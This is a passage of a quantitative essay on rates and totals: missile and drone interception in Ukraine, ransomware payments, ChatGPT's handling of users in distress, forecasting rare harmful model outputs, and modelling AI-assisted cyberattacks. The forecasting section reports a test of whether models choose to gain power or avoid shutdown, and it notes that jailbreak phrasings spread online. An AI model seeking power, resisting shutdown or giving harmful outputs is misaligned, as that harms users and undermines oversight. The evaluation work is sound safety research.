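The main problem was a shortage of interceptors for the American Patriot system, one of the few that can stop such missiles. President Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving only 12 a month. If each interception uses at least one interceptor and there are no reserves, Ukraine can stop at most 12 missiles a month, however many Russia fires.

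| Missiles fired in a month | Most that 12 interceptors can stop | Best possible interception rate | Least that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 8 |
| 40 | 12 | 30% | 28 |
| 120 | 12 | 10% | 108 |

In this situation, every missile beyond the twelfth gets through, so the catch rate falls as more are fired. Tripling the number fired from 40 to 120 nearly quadruples the number that get through. A forecast that multiplied a larger number of missiles by last month's pass-through rate would be too low. The row for 120 is close to what happened, because 331 missiles in 83 days is about 120 a month.

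Defence against drones has not shown the same weakness. Welsch found that Ukraine stopped a larger share of drones during the big attacks of June and early July than on quieter nights, when the drones were spread over more regions. The new interceptor drones probably help, since they are easier to mass-produce than Patriot missiles.

The United States approved the sale of 500 Patriot interceptors in October, according to UNIAN's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російських балістичних ракет за три місяці*. At 120 missiles a month, the interceptors would last about four months if crews fired one at each missile, or about two months if they fired two.

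### Interceptions without launches

Until August 2026, Ukraine's Air Force published every morning the number of ballistic missiles launched and the number shot down. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Air Force faces backlash* (2026) reports that the Air Force's spokesperson, Yurii Ihnat, gave security reasons for stopping but also complained about headlines. He said that if the Air Force wrote that it had intercepted none of 28 missiles, all the media would report that it had not shot down a single one.

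Ihnat promised that the total number of launches would still appear every month. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists only interceptions. These include 11 ballistic missiles, but the list does not show whether Russia fired 15 or 150 of them. The number of interceptions tends to rise with the number of attacks, so the large total may simply reflect a month with many attacks.

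### Why the counts disagree

Three counts of the drone attacks in October 2026 differ so much that they can't all be describing the same events.

| | Drones included | Launched | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Staff | Armed Shahed types only | 6,473 | 4,859 |
| OBOZ.UA | Armed drones and decoys | 6,076 | 5,294 |
| Air Force | Armed drones and decoys | not given | 7,143 |

The Air Force reported stopping over a thousand more drones than OBOZ.UA counted as launched. OBOZ.UA's launch count includes decoys but is still lower than the General Staff's, which excludes them. Dividing interceptions from one series by launches from another could therefore give an interception rate above 100%.

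Some of the differences probably come from classification. The defence ministry lists the Gerbera, a cheap Russian drone, among attack drones, while Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* calls it a decoy. OBOZ.UA complains that the Air Force has counted the jet-powered Geran-5 sometimes as a drone and sometimes as a missile.

From June to July 2026, the number of drones that got through rose from 571 to about 640 by the Monitor's figures but fell from 460 to 442 by OBOZ.UA's. Estimates of jet-powered drones in June also conflict. Texty counted about 350, which would be 6% of the month's launches in either series, while Janes reported 15%.

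Arab News' *Ukraine restricts data on Russian missile strikes as attacks surge* quotes Ihnat as saying that Russia fired more than 450 missiles in July, nearly 200 of them on ballistic trajectories. The Monitor lists 376, with 123 on ballistic trajectories. It may leave out some shorter-range missiles that the Air Force included.

An ABC News analysis, summarised by Espreso (2025), found that Ukraine stopped 4,242 of 5,312 drones in October 2025, almost the same as the Monitor's figures. ABC News and the Monitor both started from Air Force reports, so the match is only evidence that they added up the same reports correctly.

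The Air Force is a party to the war and has reasons to make its defences look good, as its decision about ballistic missiles suggests. It also has a reason to make them look short of ammunition, because Ukraine is asking its allies for more. Before August it published interception rates as low as zero, which is some evidence that it was not simply inventing successes.

Welsch estimates that actual interception rates may be higher than the Monitor's, by less than 5%. If the true rate in May was 5% higher than the Monitor's 91.5%, it was about 96%, and about 300 drones got through instead of 634.

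The Monitor's July issue is also inconsistent about drone hits. It says that they "kept falling", although the previous issue had reported a rise in June, from 458 to 485, and then says that the lower interception rate resulted in 160 additional hits. The figure of 160 is the 3.3-point fall in the rate multiplied by July's 4,861 launches. It therefore estimates how many more drones got through than would have at June's rate, and some of those will have missed. The issue also reports that missiles struck 428 locations in July, although Russia launched only 376 missiles. That is possible only if many missiles damaged several places each, or if the count includes something else.

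## Ransomware: the share of victims who pay and the total paid

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand money for the key. Many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a "leak site". Some now skip the encryption and rely on the threat alone.

An attack can fail at two stages. The intruders may never get in, or the organisation may throw them out before they have stolen or locked anything. If they get as far as a demand, the victim may refuse to pay. Most published figures concern the demand, and a year's ransom revenue is

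total paid = attacks × share of victims paying × average payment

where an attack means an intrusion that led to a demand. The share paying has fallen steeply since 2019, but the total has gone up and down and reached its record in 2023.

Failed intrusions leave few records, but sales of access to hacked networks give a very rough indication of their number. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) estimates that brokers who sell this access received at least $14 million in 2025, and gives an average price of $439 in early 2026. At that price, $14 million would cover about 32,000 sales, four times the number of victims that gangs listed in 2025. Some of the difference isn't due to failed intrusions, because brokers also sell to each other and to criminals who don't use ransomware.

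### Payments and attacks since 2019

Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, publishes the share of its clients who pay. That share was about 85% in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, a second-hand summary, and 28% in early 2024, according to Paganini's *Ransomware payments hit record low* (2025). The later figures come from Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) and *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

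Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments worldwide. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) adds up payments that financial institutions reported to the US Treasury. The leak-site count for 2025 is from Poddar's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026).

| | Share paying, Coveware | Share paying, Chainalysis | Total, Chainalysis | Total, FinCEN | Incidents, FinCEN | Leak-site posts |
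| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | about 85% | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | – | – | over $820m | – | – | – |
| 2021 | – | – | over $820m | nearly $1bn | 1,403 | – |
| 2022 | – | 78.9% | – | about $620m | 1,206 | – |
| 2023 | – | 72.2% | $1.25bn | about $1.1bn | 1,512 | – |
| 2024 | 28% (early) | 62.8% | $892m | $734m | 1,476 | about 5,300 |
| 2025 | 23% (July to September) | 28.8% | $820m | – | – | nearly 8,000 |
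| 2026 | under 23% (April to June) | – | – | – | – | – |

FinCEN's total for 2022 and the leak-site count for 2024 are calculated from the percentage changes in the following year. Chainalysis's 2023 total comes from its *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* places the 2025 total somewhat below those of 2020 and 2021. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives the share of victims who paid in 2024 as 62.8%, but Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives 63.8%. Infosecurity Magazine's rounded figure of 63% is consistent with 62.8% but not with 63.8%, which would round to 64%.

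The FinCEN and Chainalysis totals measure different things. FinCEN's reports can include attempted payments, and its yearly totals add up to about $2.46 billion, although it gives the three-year total as "more than $2.1 billion". Chainalysis misses payments until it has linked the receiving addresses to a gang.

Ransomware losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose significantly in 2025, according to SC Media's *Cyber-enabled fraud, ransomware losses spike, FBI reports*. But CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that an unknown number of victims never report, so complaints are a poor measure of the number of attacks.

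### Which factor moved the total

FinCEN's data cannot be used to calculate the share of victims who pay, because only 176 of its 7,395 reports concern victims who did not pay. Its incident count is therefore roughly the number of attacks times the share of victims who pay, and dividing the total paid by that count gives an average payment.

| | Incidents, mostly with payment | Average per incident | Total |
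| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 to 2022 | × 0.86 | about × 0.72 | about × 0.62 |
| 2022 to 2023 | × 1.25 | × 1.41 | × 1.77 |
| 2023 to 2024 | × 0.98 | × 0.68 | × 0.67 |

In all three years, the average payment changed by more than the number of incidents. Money Laundering News' *Has Ransomware Peaked* (2025) is the source for the 2021 total, which it reports as more than double the 2020 total. Chainalysis's totals show no comparable jump, so banks may simply have reported more cases in 2021, much as American police came to record more assaults.

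Reed suggests in *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* that the fall in 2022 was due to the war in Ukraine, police takedowns and more victims refusing to pay. For the fall in 2024, FinCEN points to police operations against two large gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit. Those operations would explain the smaller average payment. Between 2022 and 2024, ALPHV/BlackCat took in about $1.1 million per incident, while Akira, which had slightly more incidents, took in about $320,000. If Akira's attacks replace ALPHV/BlackCat's, the average payment falls even if neither gang lowers its demands.

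In Chainalysis's figures for 2024, the total paid fell by 29% and the share of victims who paid fell by 13%. Unless there were fewer attacks, the average payment therefore fell by at least 18%.

Whether the average payment rose or fell in 2025 depends on which estimate of the share of victims who paid is used. Leak-site posts rose by 50%, and Chainalysis estimates that the total paid fell by 8%.

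- With Chainalysis's own shares, which fell from 62.8% to 28.8%, the number of payers dropped by 31% and the average payment rose by about a third.
- With Coveware's shares, which fell from 28% to 23%, the number of payers rose by 23% and the average payment fell by a quarter.

Even the 8% fall in the total is doubtful. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million as it identified more payments. Its first estimate for 2025, $820 million, is slightly above its first estimate for 2024, and it expects the final figure to approach or exceed $900 million. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports that Chainalysis also raised its 2022 total by 24%. Chainalysis later raised its 2023 total from $1.1 billion to $1.25 billion.

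The average amount paid per case can also rise while fewer victims pay. From July to September 2025, 23% of Coveware's clients paid, and the average payment was $376,941. That comes to about $87,000 per client, counting those who paid nothing. From April to June 2026, the share who paid hit a record low, but the average payment was $1,880,612. At that average, the amount per client would be above $87,000 unless fewer than 5% paid, and even among clients who faced only data theft, 15% paid. Coveware attributes the high average to a few very large payments, many of them by law firms, so it may not last.

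### How each source selects victims

Gangs mostly use leak sites to punish or pressure victims who haven't paid, so leak-site posts can rise when more victims refuse, even if attacks don't increase. The SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* raises this possibility. For example, if gangs attacked 10,000 organisations each year and posted every victim that refused, each additional refusal would add a post without any additional attack.

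| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Victims who pay | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Leak-site posts | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| True share paying | 50% | 25% |
| Payers divided by posts | 100% | 33% |

An analyst who treated the number of posts as the number of attacks would report a 50% rise in attacks when there was no rise. The analyst would also get the payment rate wrong in both years and report that it fell by two thirds when it fell by half.

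If posts in 2024 and 2025 listed only victims who refused to pay, Chainalysis's payment shares imply that the number of attacks fell by 22% in 2025, while Coveware's imply that it rose by 40%. The size of the change is therefore uncertain, and perhaps its direction is too.

Chainalysis says the share of victims who paid "potentially" reached an all-time low, and links this to the rise in claimed victims. A drop from 63% to 29% in one year is hard to believe when Coveware's share moved by only a few percentage points. The 63% figure is also in doubt, because *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* said that less than half of the incidents recorded in 2024 led to payment.

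Gangs also lie about their victims. After the police operation against LockBit, as many as 68% of the victims on its site were repeats or made up, according to an analyst quoted in the same report. More than 100 organisations appeared on two or more leak sites in 2024.

Coveware's share has a different problem, since it covers only organisations that hired Coveware. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, more than twice Coveware's latest share. Coveware also includes victims who faced only data theft, who pay less often, but this explains little of the gap. It confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten cases in the third quarter of 2025. If 19% of the remaining victims paid, as Coveware reports for theft alone, the rate among encrypted victims was still only about 23%.

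Most of the gap must come from which organisations each source covers. Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries. Coveware advises its clients against routine payment, which probably lowers their payment rate. But victims with good backups may never need to hire Coveware, which would leave it with clients who are more likely to pay. A decline in Coveware's rate is therefore better evidence than the rate itself, provided its clientele hasn't changed much.

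### How criminals responded to refusals

Gangs that earn less per attack could attack more often. Leak-site posts are weak evidence of this, for the reasons above. FinCEN's data offer some independent support. The number of incidents in which victims paid was nearly level from 2023 to 2024, so if the share of victims who paid fell by 13%, as Chainalysis's figures imply, attacks must have risen by about 12%. But this calculation applies a worldwide share to American reports.

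Attacks also became cheaper to start. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that the monitoring firm Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen passwords. Cheaper access would have encouraged more attacks even if victims had kept paying, so a rise in attacks would not prove that victims' refusals to pay caused it.

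The evidence is mixed on whether ransomware gangs are shifting toward smaller or larger victims. Corsin Camichel, who runs the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, sees more attacks on small and medium-sized firms, which gangs expect to pay faster. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* says that more gangs are going after larger victims. Among Coveware's clients, the median victim's size rose from 362 employees in the third quarter of 2025 to 750 in the second quarter of 2026.

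Both descriptions may be right about different gangs. In 2025 Coveware described a split between groups such as Akira, which carry out many attacks and demand small ransoms, and groups that spend heavily on getting into large companies. It argues that shrinking profits drove the move toward large companies. It has seen criminals offer an employee a share of the ransom for access, and walk into law offices posing as IT staff. These methods are consistent with that explanation but don't show that it's correct. A better test would compare how much attacks changed in industries or countries where the share of victims who pay fell by different amounts.

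Chainalysis reports that the median ransom payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that gangs demanded more, because a median can also rise when small payments disappear. Suppose 45 victims pay $1,000 each, 20 pay $12,000 and 35 pay $200,000. The median is $12,000. If the 45 smallest payers refuse the next year and the others pay the same amounts, the median rises to $200,000, although the total falls by less than 1%. This could have happened in 2025, since some gangs' payments had clustered below $1,000 the year before. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* reports that a Chainalysis researcher attributed the increase to unusually large payments, but a few of those would barely move a median.

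The evidence that gangs made up for refusals with larger demands is weaker still. Sophos found that median demands and payments both fell in its latest survey. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* found that the gap between demands and payments had reached 53% in late 2024. It also found that final payments were typically $150,000 to $250,000 whatever the opening demand, so a gang that doubles its demand may collect no more.

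### Harm that payments leave out

Victims who refuse to pay a ransom still lose data and working time, and they have to pay to rebuild their systems. The casino company MGM paid no ransom and put its damage at over $100 million, according to ASIS International. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of economic damage. That is three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced worldwide that year.

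The total harm to victims is therefore closer to

attacks × (other damage per attack + share paying × average payment)

Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, up 11% on the previous survey. Suppose each attack causes that much damage besides any ransom, whether or not the victim pays, and the average payment stays at $400,000. If attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while the share of victims who pay drops from 50% to 25%, ransom payments fall from $200 million to $150 million, but total harm rises by 42%, from $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion. In this example, refusing to pay does not reduce the other damage that year, but it may prevent later attacks by making them less profitable, which is Coveware's main argument for refusing.

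Paying does not reliably prevent the damage from stolen data either. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid, which the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 thieves took millions of customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but Coveware says a second criminal group had kept samples and the victims' names, and could keep extorting those victims.

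## Small failure rates in an AI service with a billion weekly users

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Some of them write to it about suicide, and a bad answer could do serious harm. Each of these conversations counts as an attempt, even though nobody is attacking anyone.

OpenAI has estimated how many users have such conversations and how much its models' answers have improved. These figures are enough to compare the improvement with the growth in users, but not to count the people harmed.

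### From a share of users to a number of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI (2025) reported over 800 million weekly users at its developer conference, so this rate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

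| | Weekly users | People at a share of 0.15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 1.2 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.35 million |
| Summer 2026 | 1 billion | 1.5 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.8 million |

All the user numbers for 2026 come from OpenAI. CTV News reported those for February and summer, and ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported the one for September. Each figure in the last column is the share multiplied by the number of users, and only the first row uses a share and a user number from the same period. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported the figure of 1.35 million in August 2026, using the share from October 2025.

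The share may have changed since then, because new users can differ from old ones. If only 0.10% of the 400 million additional users have such conversations, the total for September 2026 is 1.6 million instead of 1.8 million.

OpenAI's later release *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of test conversations about mental health, but it doesn't help update the share. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, 28.3% of the 1,215 synthetic conversations are emergencies, and the developers warn that the mix of topics doesn't match how often each topic comes up in ChatGPT.

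OpenAI also estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder converts these shares to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Because one person can belong to several groups, the number of people in at least one of the three groups is between 1.2 million and 3 million at 800 million users.

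### Distress, bad answers and injuries

The 1.2 million are people who showed signs of distress. To get from there to injuries takes two more factors:

people injured = users in distress × share who get a bad answer × share of those whom the answer harms

Most of these users would presumably have been in distress without ChatGPT, so counting them as its victims would be like counting a hospital's patients as people it had injured. The number could even rise because ChatGPT gives good answers and more people in distress turn to it.

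The last factor is the hardest to estimate. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The article adds that these links do not establish that the chatbot caused the events. The list may omit cases that never reached a court or a newspaper, and it may include deaths that would have happened anyway.

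### How much the answers improved

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the main update to 3 October 2025. OpenAI measured the effect in three ways. It estimated how often the updated model's answers in real conversations fell short of its rules, compared with the August version of GPT-5. It ran an automated test of both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic. It also asked clinicians to rate answers from the updated model and from GPT-4o, an older model.

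| Fall in the rate of bad answers | Real conversations | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The middle column is calculated from the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's rules. On suicide and self-harm, that share rose from 77% to 91%, so bad answers fell from 23% to 9%.

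The automated test shows an improvement similar to that in real conversations about suicide, but a much larger one for psychosis and mania. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the 9% by 1.2 million people would therefore be a mistake. OpenAI reports how much the rate of bad answers fell in real conversations but not the rate itself, so the number of bad answers is unknown.

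The clinicians' ratings show smaller improvements, partly because they compare the new model with a different predecessor. Disagreement between clinicians may also contribute, since they agreed on only 71 to 77% of ratings. If each clinician got 15% of ratings wrong, in either direction, and their errors were independent, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. If the true rate of bad answers fell from 20% to 5%, clinicians with that error rate would measure a fall from 29% to 18.5%, which is a reduction of 36% instead of 75%.

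None of the columns measures how harmful the answers were. An answer that omits a crisis line and one that encourages suicide could both break the rules. If the update mostly removed minor violations, harm fell by a smaller percentage than the failure rate did.

Independent evidence suggests that newer models are better. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, tested 77 model variants in over 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Every model was tested with the same simulated users, so the rates allow a fair comparison between models. But many of these users were deliberately difficult cases, so the rates don't show how often real users get such answers.

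### The improvement and the growth in users

ChatGPT's weekly users increased by half in about a year. By the break-even formula, this cancels a fall of one third in the rate of bad answers. Suppose 3% of users in distress got a bad answer in October 2025, and 2% did a year later:

1.2 million × 3% = 36,000 people a week

1.8 million × 2% = 36,000 people a week

The 3% and 2% are invented, but the result is the same for any starting rate.

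OpenAI's estimated improvement is almost twice as large as that. A 65% fall reduces the 3% to 1.05%, and the number of people who get a bad answer falls by almost half, to 18,900 a week. The user base would have to reach about 2.3 billion to cancel the improvement, which would take a little over two and a half years from October 2025 at 50% growth a year.

So by OpenAI's figures, the improvement more than offset the growth in users. This assumes that the share of users in distress stayed at 0.15% and that the 65% fall lasted. OpenAI measured both figures itself.

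### False alarms when the event is rare

OpenAI cannot have people read every conversation, so it has to rely on automated detection. Suppose a detector catches 80% of users with explicit signs of suicidal intent, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users with explicit signs | 120 | 30 | 150 |
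| Other users | about 1,000 | about 98,850 | 99,850 |

There are about eight false alarms for each true case, and there would still be almost seven if the detector caught all 150 true cases. The ratio is worse for messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would give about 100 false alarms for each true case.

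This also makes the share of users in distress hard to estimate. The detector flags 1.12% of users, and an analyst has to subtract the false alarms to arrive at 0.15%. If the analyst assumes the detector flags 1% of ordinary users but it actually flags 1.05%, a difference of one in 2,000, the true share is only 0.09%. At 800 million users, that is about 700,000 people instead of 1.2 million.

Checking flagged conversations by hand would reveal most of the false alarms. Missed cases are harder to find, because in this example a reviewer would have to check about 3,300 unflagged users to find one. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer cases, but it doesn't give the detector's error rates. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A new share of 0.10% or 0.20% could therefore reflect a better detector, just as recorded assaults can rise because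 the police record a larger share of them.

False alarms matter even more when a detector triggers some action. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* describes a feature that lets adult users name a contact for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk. A small team of trained people reviews each case before OpenAI sends an alert, and tries to finish the review within an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of all 1.2 billion weekly users, the team would have to review 12 million false alarms a week. Only some users will have named a contact, but the detector probably still has to wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of users.

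A detector set to raise fewer false alarms misses more people. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested parental alerts with more than a dozen teen accounts. Alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all, and only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced any. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the alerts were active, but Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked to a parent's for long enough. The result is what one would expect from such a detector, but so few accounts can't show how many cases it misses overall.

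### Rates per user, per conversation and per message

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but only 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The share of messages is lower, even though it includes implicit signs, mainly because people in distress also write about other things. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 messages in a week, and two of them each send 20 messages about suicide. Then 0.2% of users are affected, but only 0.04% of messages.

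The weekly share alone isn't enough to calculate how many people have such conversations in a year. The total would be 1.2 million if the same people had them every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week.

In 2026, according to Digital Trends, OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The failure rate per response fell from 14% to about 1%, a drop of about 93%. If each response fails independently, the chance of at least one failure in a 20-response conversation fell from 95% to about 18%, a smaller drop of about 81%.

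Failures probably aren't independent, because a conversation that has gone wrong once is likely to go wrong again. With a per-response failure rate of 1%, the share of conversations containing a failure could be anywhere from 1%, if every response in those conversations were bad, to 20%, if no conversation had more than one failure.

### Forecasting failures that tests do not find

A test of 1,000 queries that finds no bad answers gives only an upper bound on their rate. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to learn more from such a test by measuring how close each query came to producing a bad answer.

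A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a bad output its elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same question many times, but this takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model.

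They then forecast the most dangerous query in a much larger set:

1. They convert each test query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
2. They take the ten highest scores, and note what share of the test queries scored at least as high as each of them.
3. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares, plotted against the scores.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

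On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The following invented example has 1,000 test queries and uses only two of the ten points to draw the line.

| Share of queries at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability | −log₁₀ p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
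| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

The last column falls by a third at each step. No query in the test had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful output, but the forecast for 100,000 queries is that one will have about a 1 in 60 chance.

The line should be straight if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three distributions that the largest values in many kinds of data tend toward. Jones and colleagues assume that they do, by analogy with how language models improve with more training. The analogy makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

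They also use the extended line to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among all n.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude models and compared forecasts from small samples of these queries with the results from larger samples.

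Forecasts of the true probability for the most dangerous of 90,000 queries, made using 900 queries, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, this fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

The new method still did better than a simpler one that fits a curve to all the test queries instead of the ten most dangerous. The simpler method's average error was equivalent to a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

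In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time. This test is closer to real misuse, but an answer can contain the keyword and still be useless.

The method also worked for harm that users don't ask for. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as those a business might give a model to make it a health assistant, and tested whether the model would choose actions that gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it isn't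 limited to a list of options.

### Where the forecasts can fail

Because the line depends on only ten queries, chance differences between them can greatly change its predictions far beyond the test. In the invented example, suppose the most dangerous of the 1,000 queries still has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the probability for the tenth most dangerous varies. The table shows how often the line then predicts a query that works at least half the time.

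| Tenth-highest probability in the test | Queries for each one that works at least half the time | Expected number among a billion queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 4.6 million | about 120 million | about 9 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 2.4 billion | about 0.4 |
| 1 in 215,000 | about 1 trillion | about 0.001 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of more than 8,000, although the three tests look much the same and none produced a bad answer. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

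Jones and colleagues tested the method on sets at most about 1,000 times as large as the sample. A billion queries in use is a million times as many as 1,000 test queries. They expect the forecasts to work at that scale too, but checking would have required millions to billions of queries, which was too expensive. If the straight line bends beyond the tested range, the forecast will be wrong even if they fitted the line carefully.

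The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. A company can get closer to this by sampling queries from its existing users, but users change how they use a model as it improves. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they search for queries that work and then repeat them. If someone finds a phrasing that works half the time and posts it online, thousands of people may use it within a day, even if the forecast was one such query in a billion.

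Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic, so that a company can watch the highest probabilities rise and update its forecasts. This should work well for gradual changes, but it gives little warning of an attack that works the first time someone tries it.

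## Estimating AI-assisted attacks from the number of attackers and attempts

A company can count the requests its AI system receives, but not the attacks people go on to attempt with its help. Anyone estimating the harm from AI misuse therefore has to estimate both the number of attempted attacks and the chance that each one succeeds.

### Splitting volume in two

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the volume of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts that each one makes:

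yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

AI could raise both the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. A tool that makes attacks easier may bring in people who couldn't attack before, and a tool that saves time lets existing criminals attack more often.

Murray and colleagues apply the formula to nine scenarios, from an amateur's fake-invoice scam to spying by a leading state. They first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, using police reports, security companies' data and past cases. To get the probability of success, they break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They estimate how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has, then multiply these probabilities.

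Murray and colleagues next asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their answers, and then revised them. This took so much work that the researchers did it for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, they prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of expert. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies these values to get a range for yearly harm.

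### How many attacks a ransomware gang makes

In the ransomware scenario, gangs of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees and hope for ransoms of around $100,000. Murray and colleagues found no direct count of such a gang's attacks, so they estimated the number in three ways.

- **Working time.** They assume that half of attacks fail after one person-day of work, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. The average is 4.25 person-days, which they round up to five. Six people working full time could then make six attacks a week. They halve this because people have to wait for each other, which gives about 150 attacks a year.
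- **Past successes.** They estimate that each gang member achieves three or four successful break-ins a year. If 10% of attacks succeed technically, ten people make about 350 attacks a year.
- **Income.** They assume that a gang needs about 12 paid ransoms a year to keep going. If 10% of attacks succeed technically and 30% of those victims pay, the gang has to make 12 / (0.10 × 0.30) = 400 attacks.

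They settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, because they trust the estimate from working time most.

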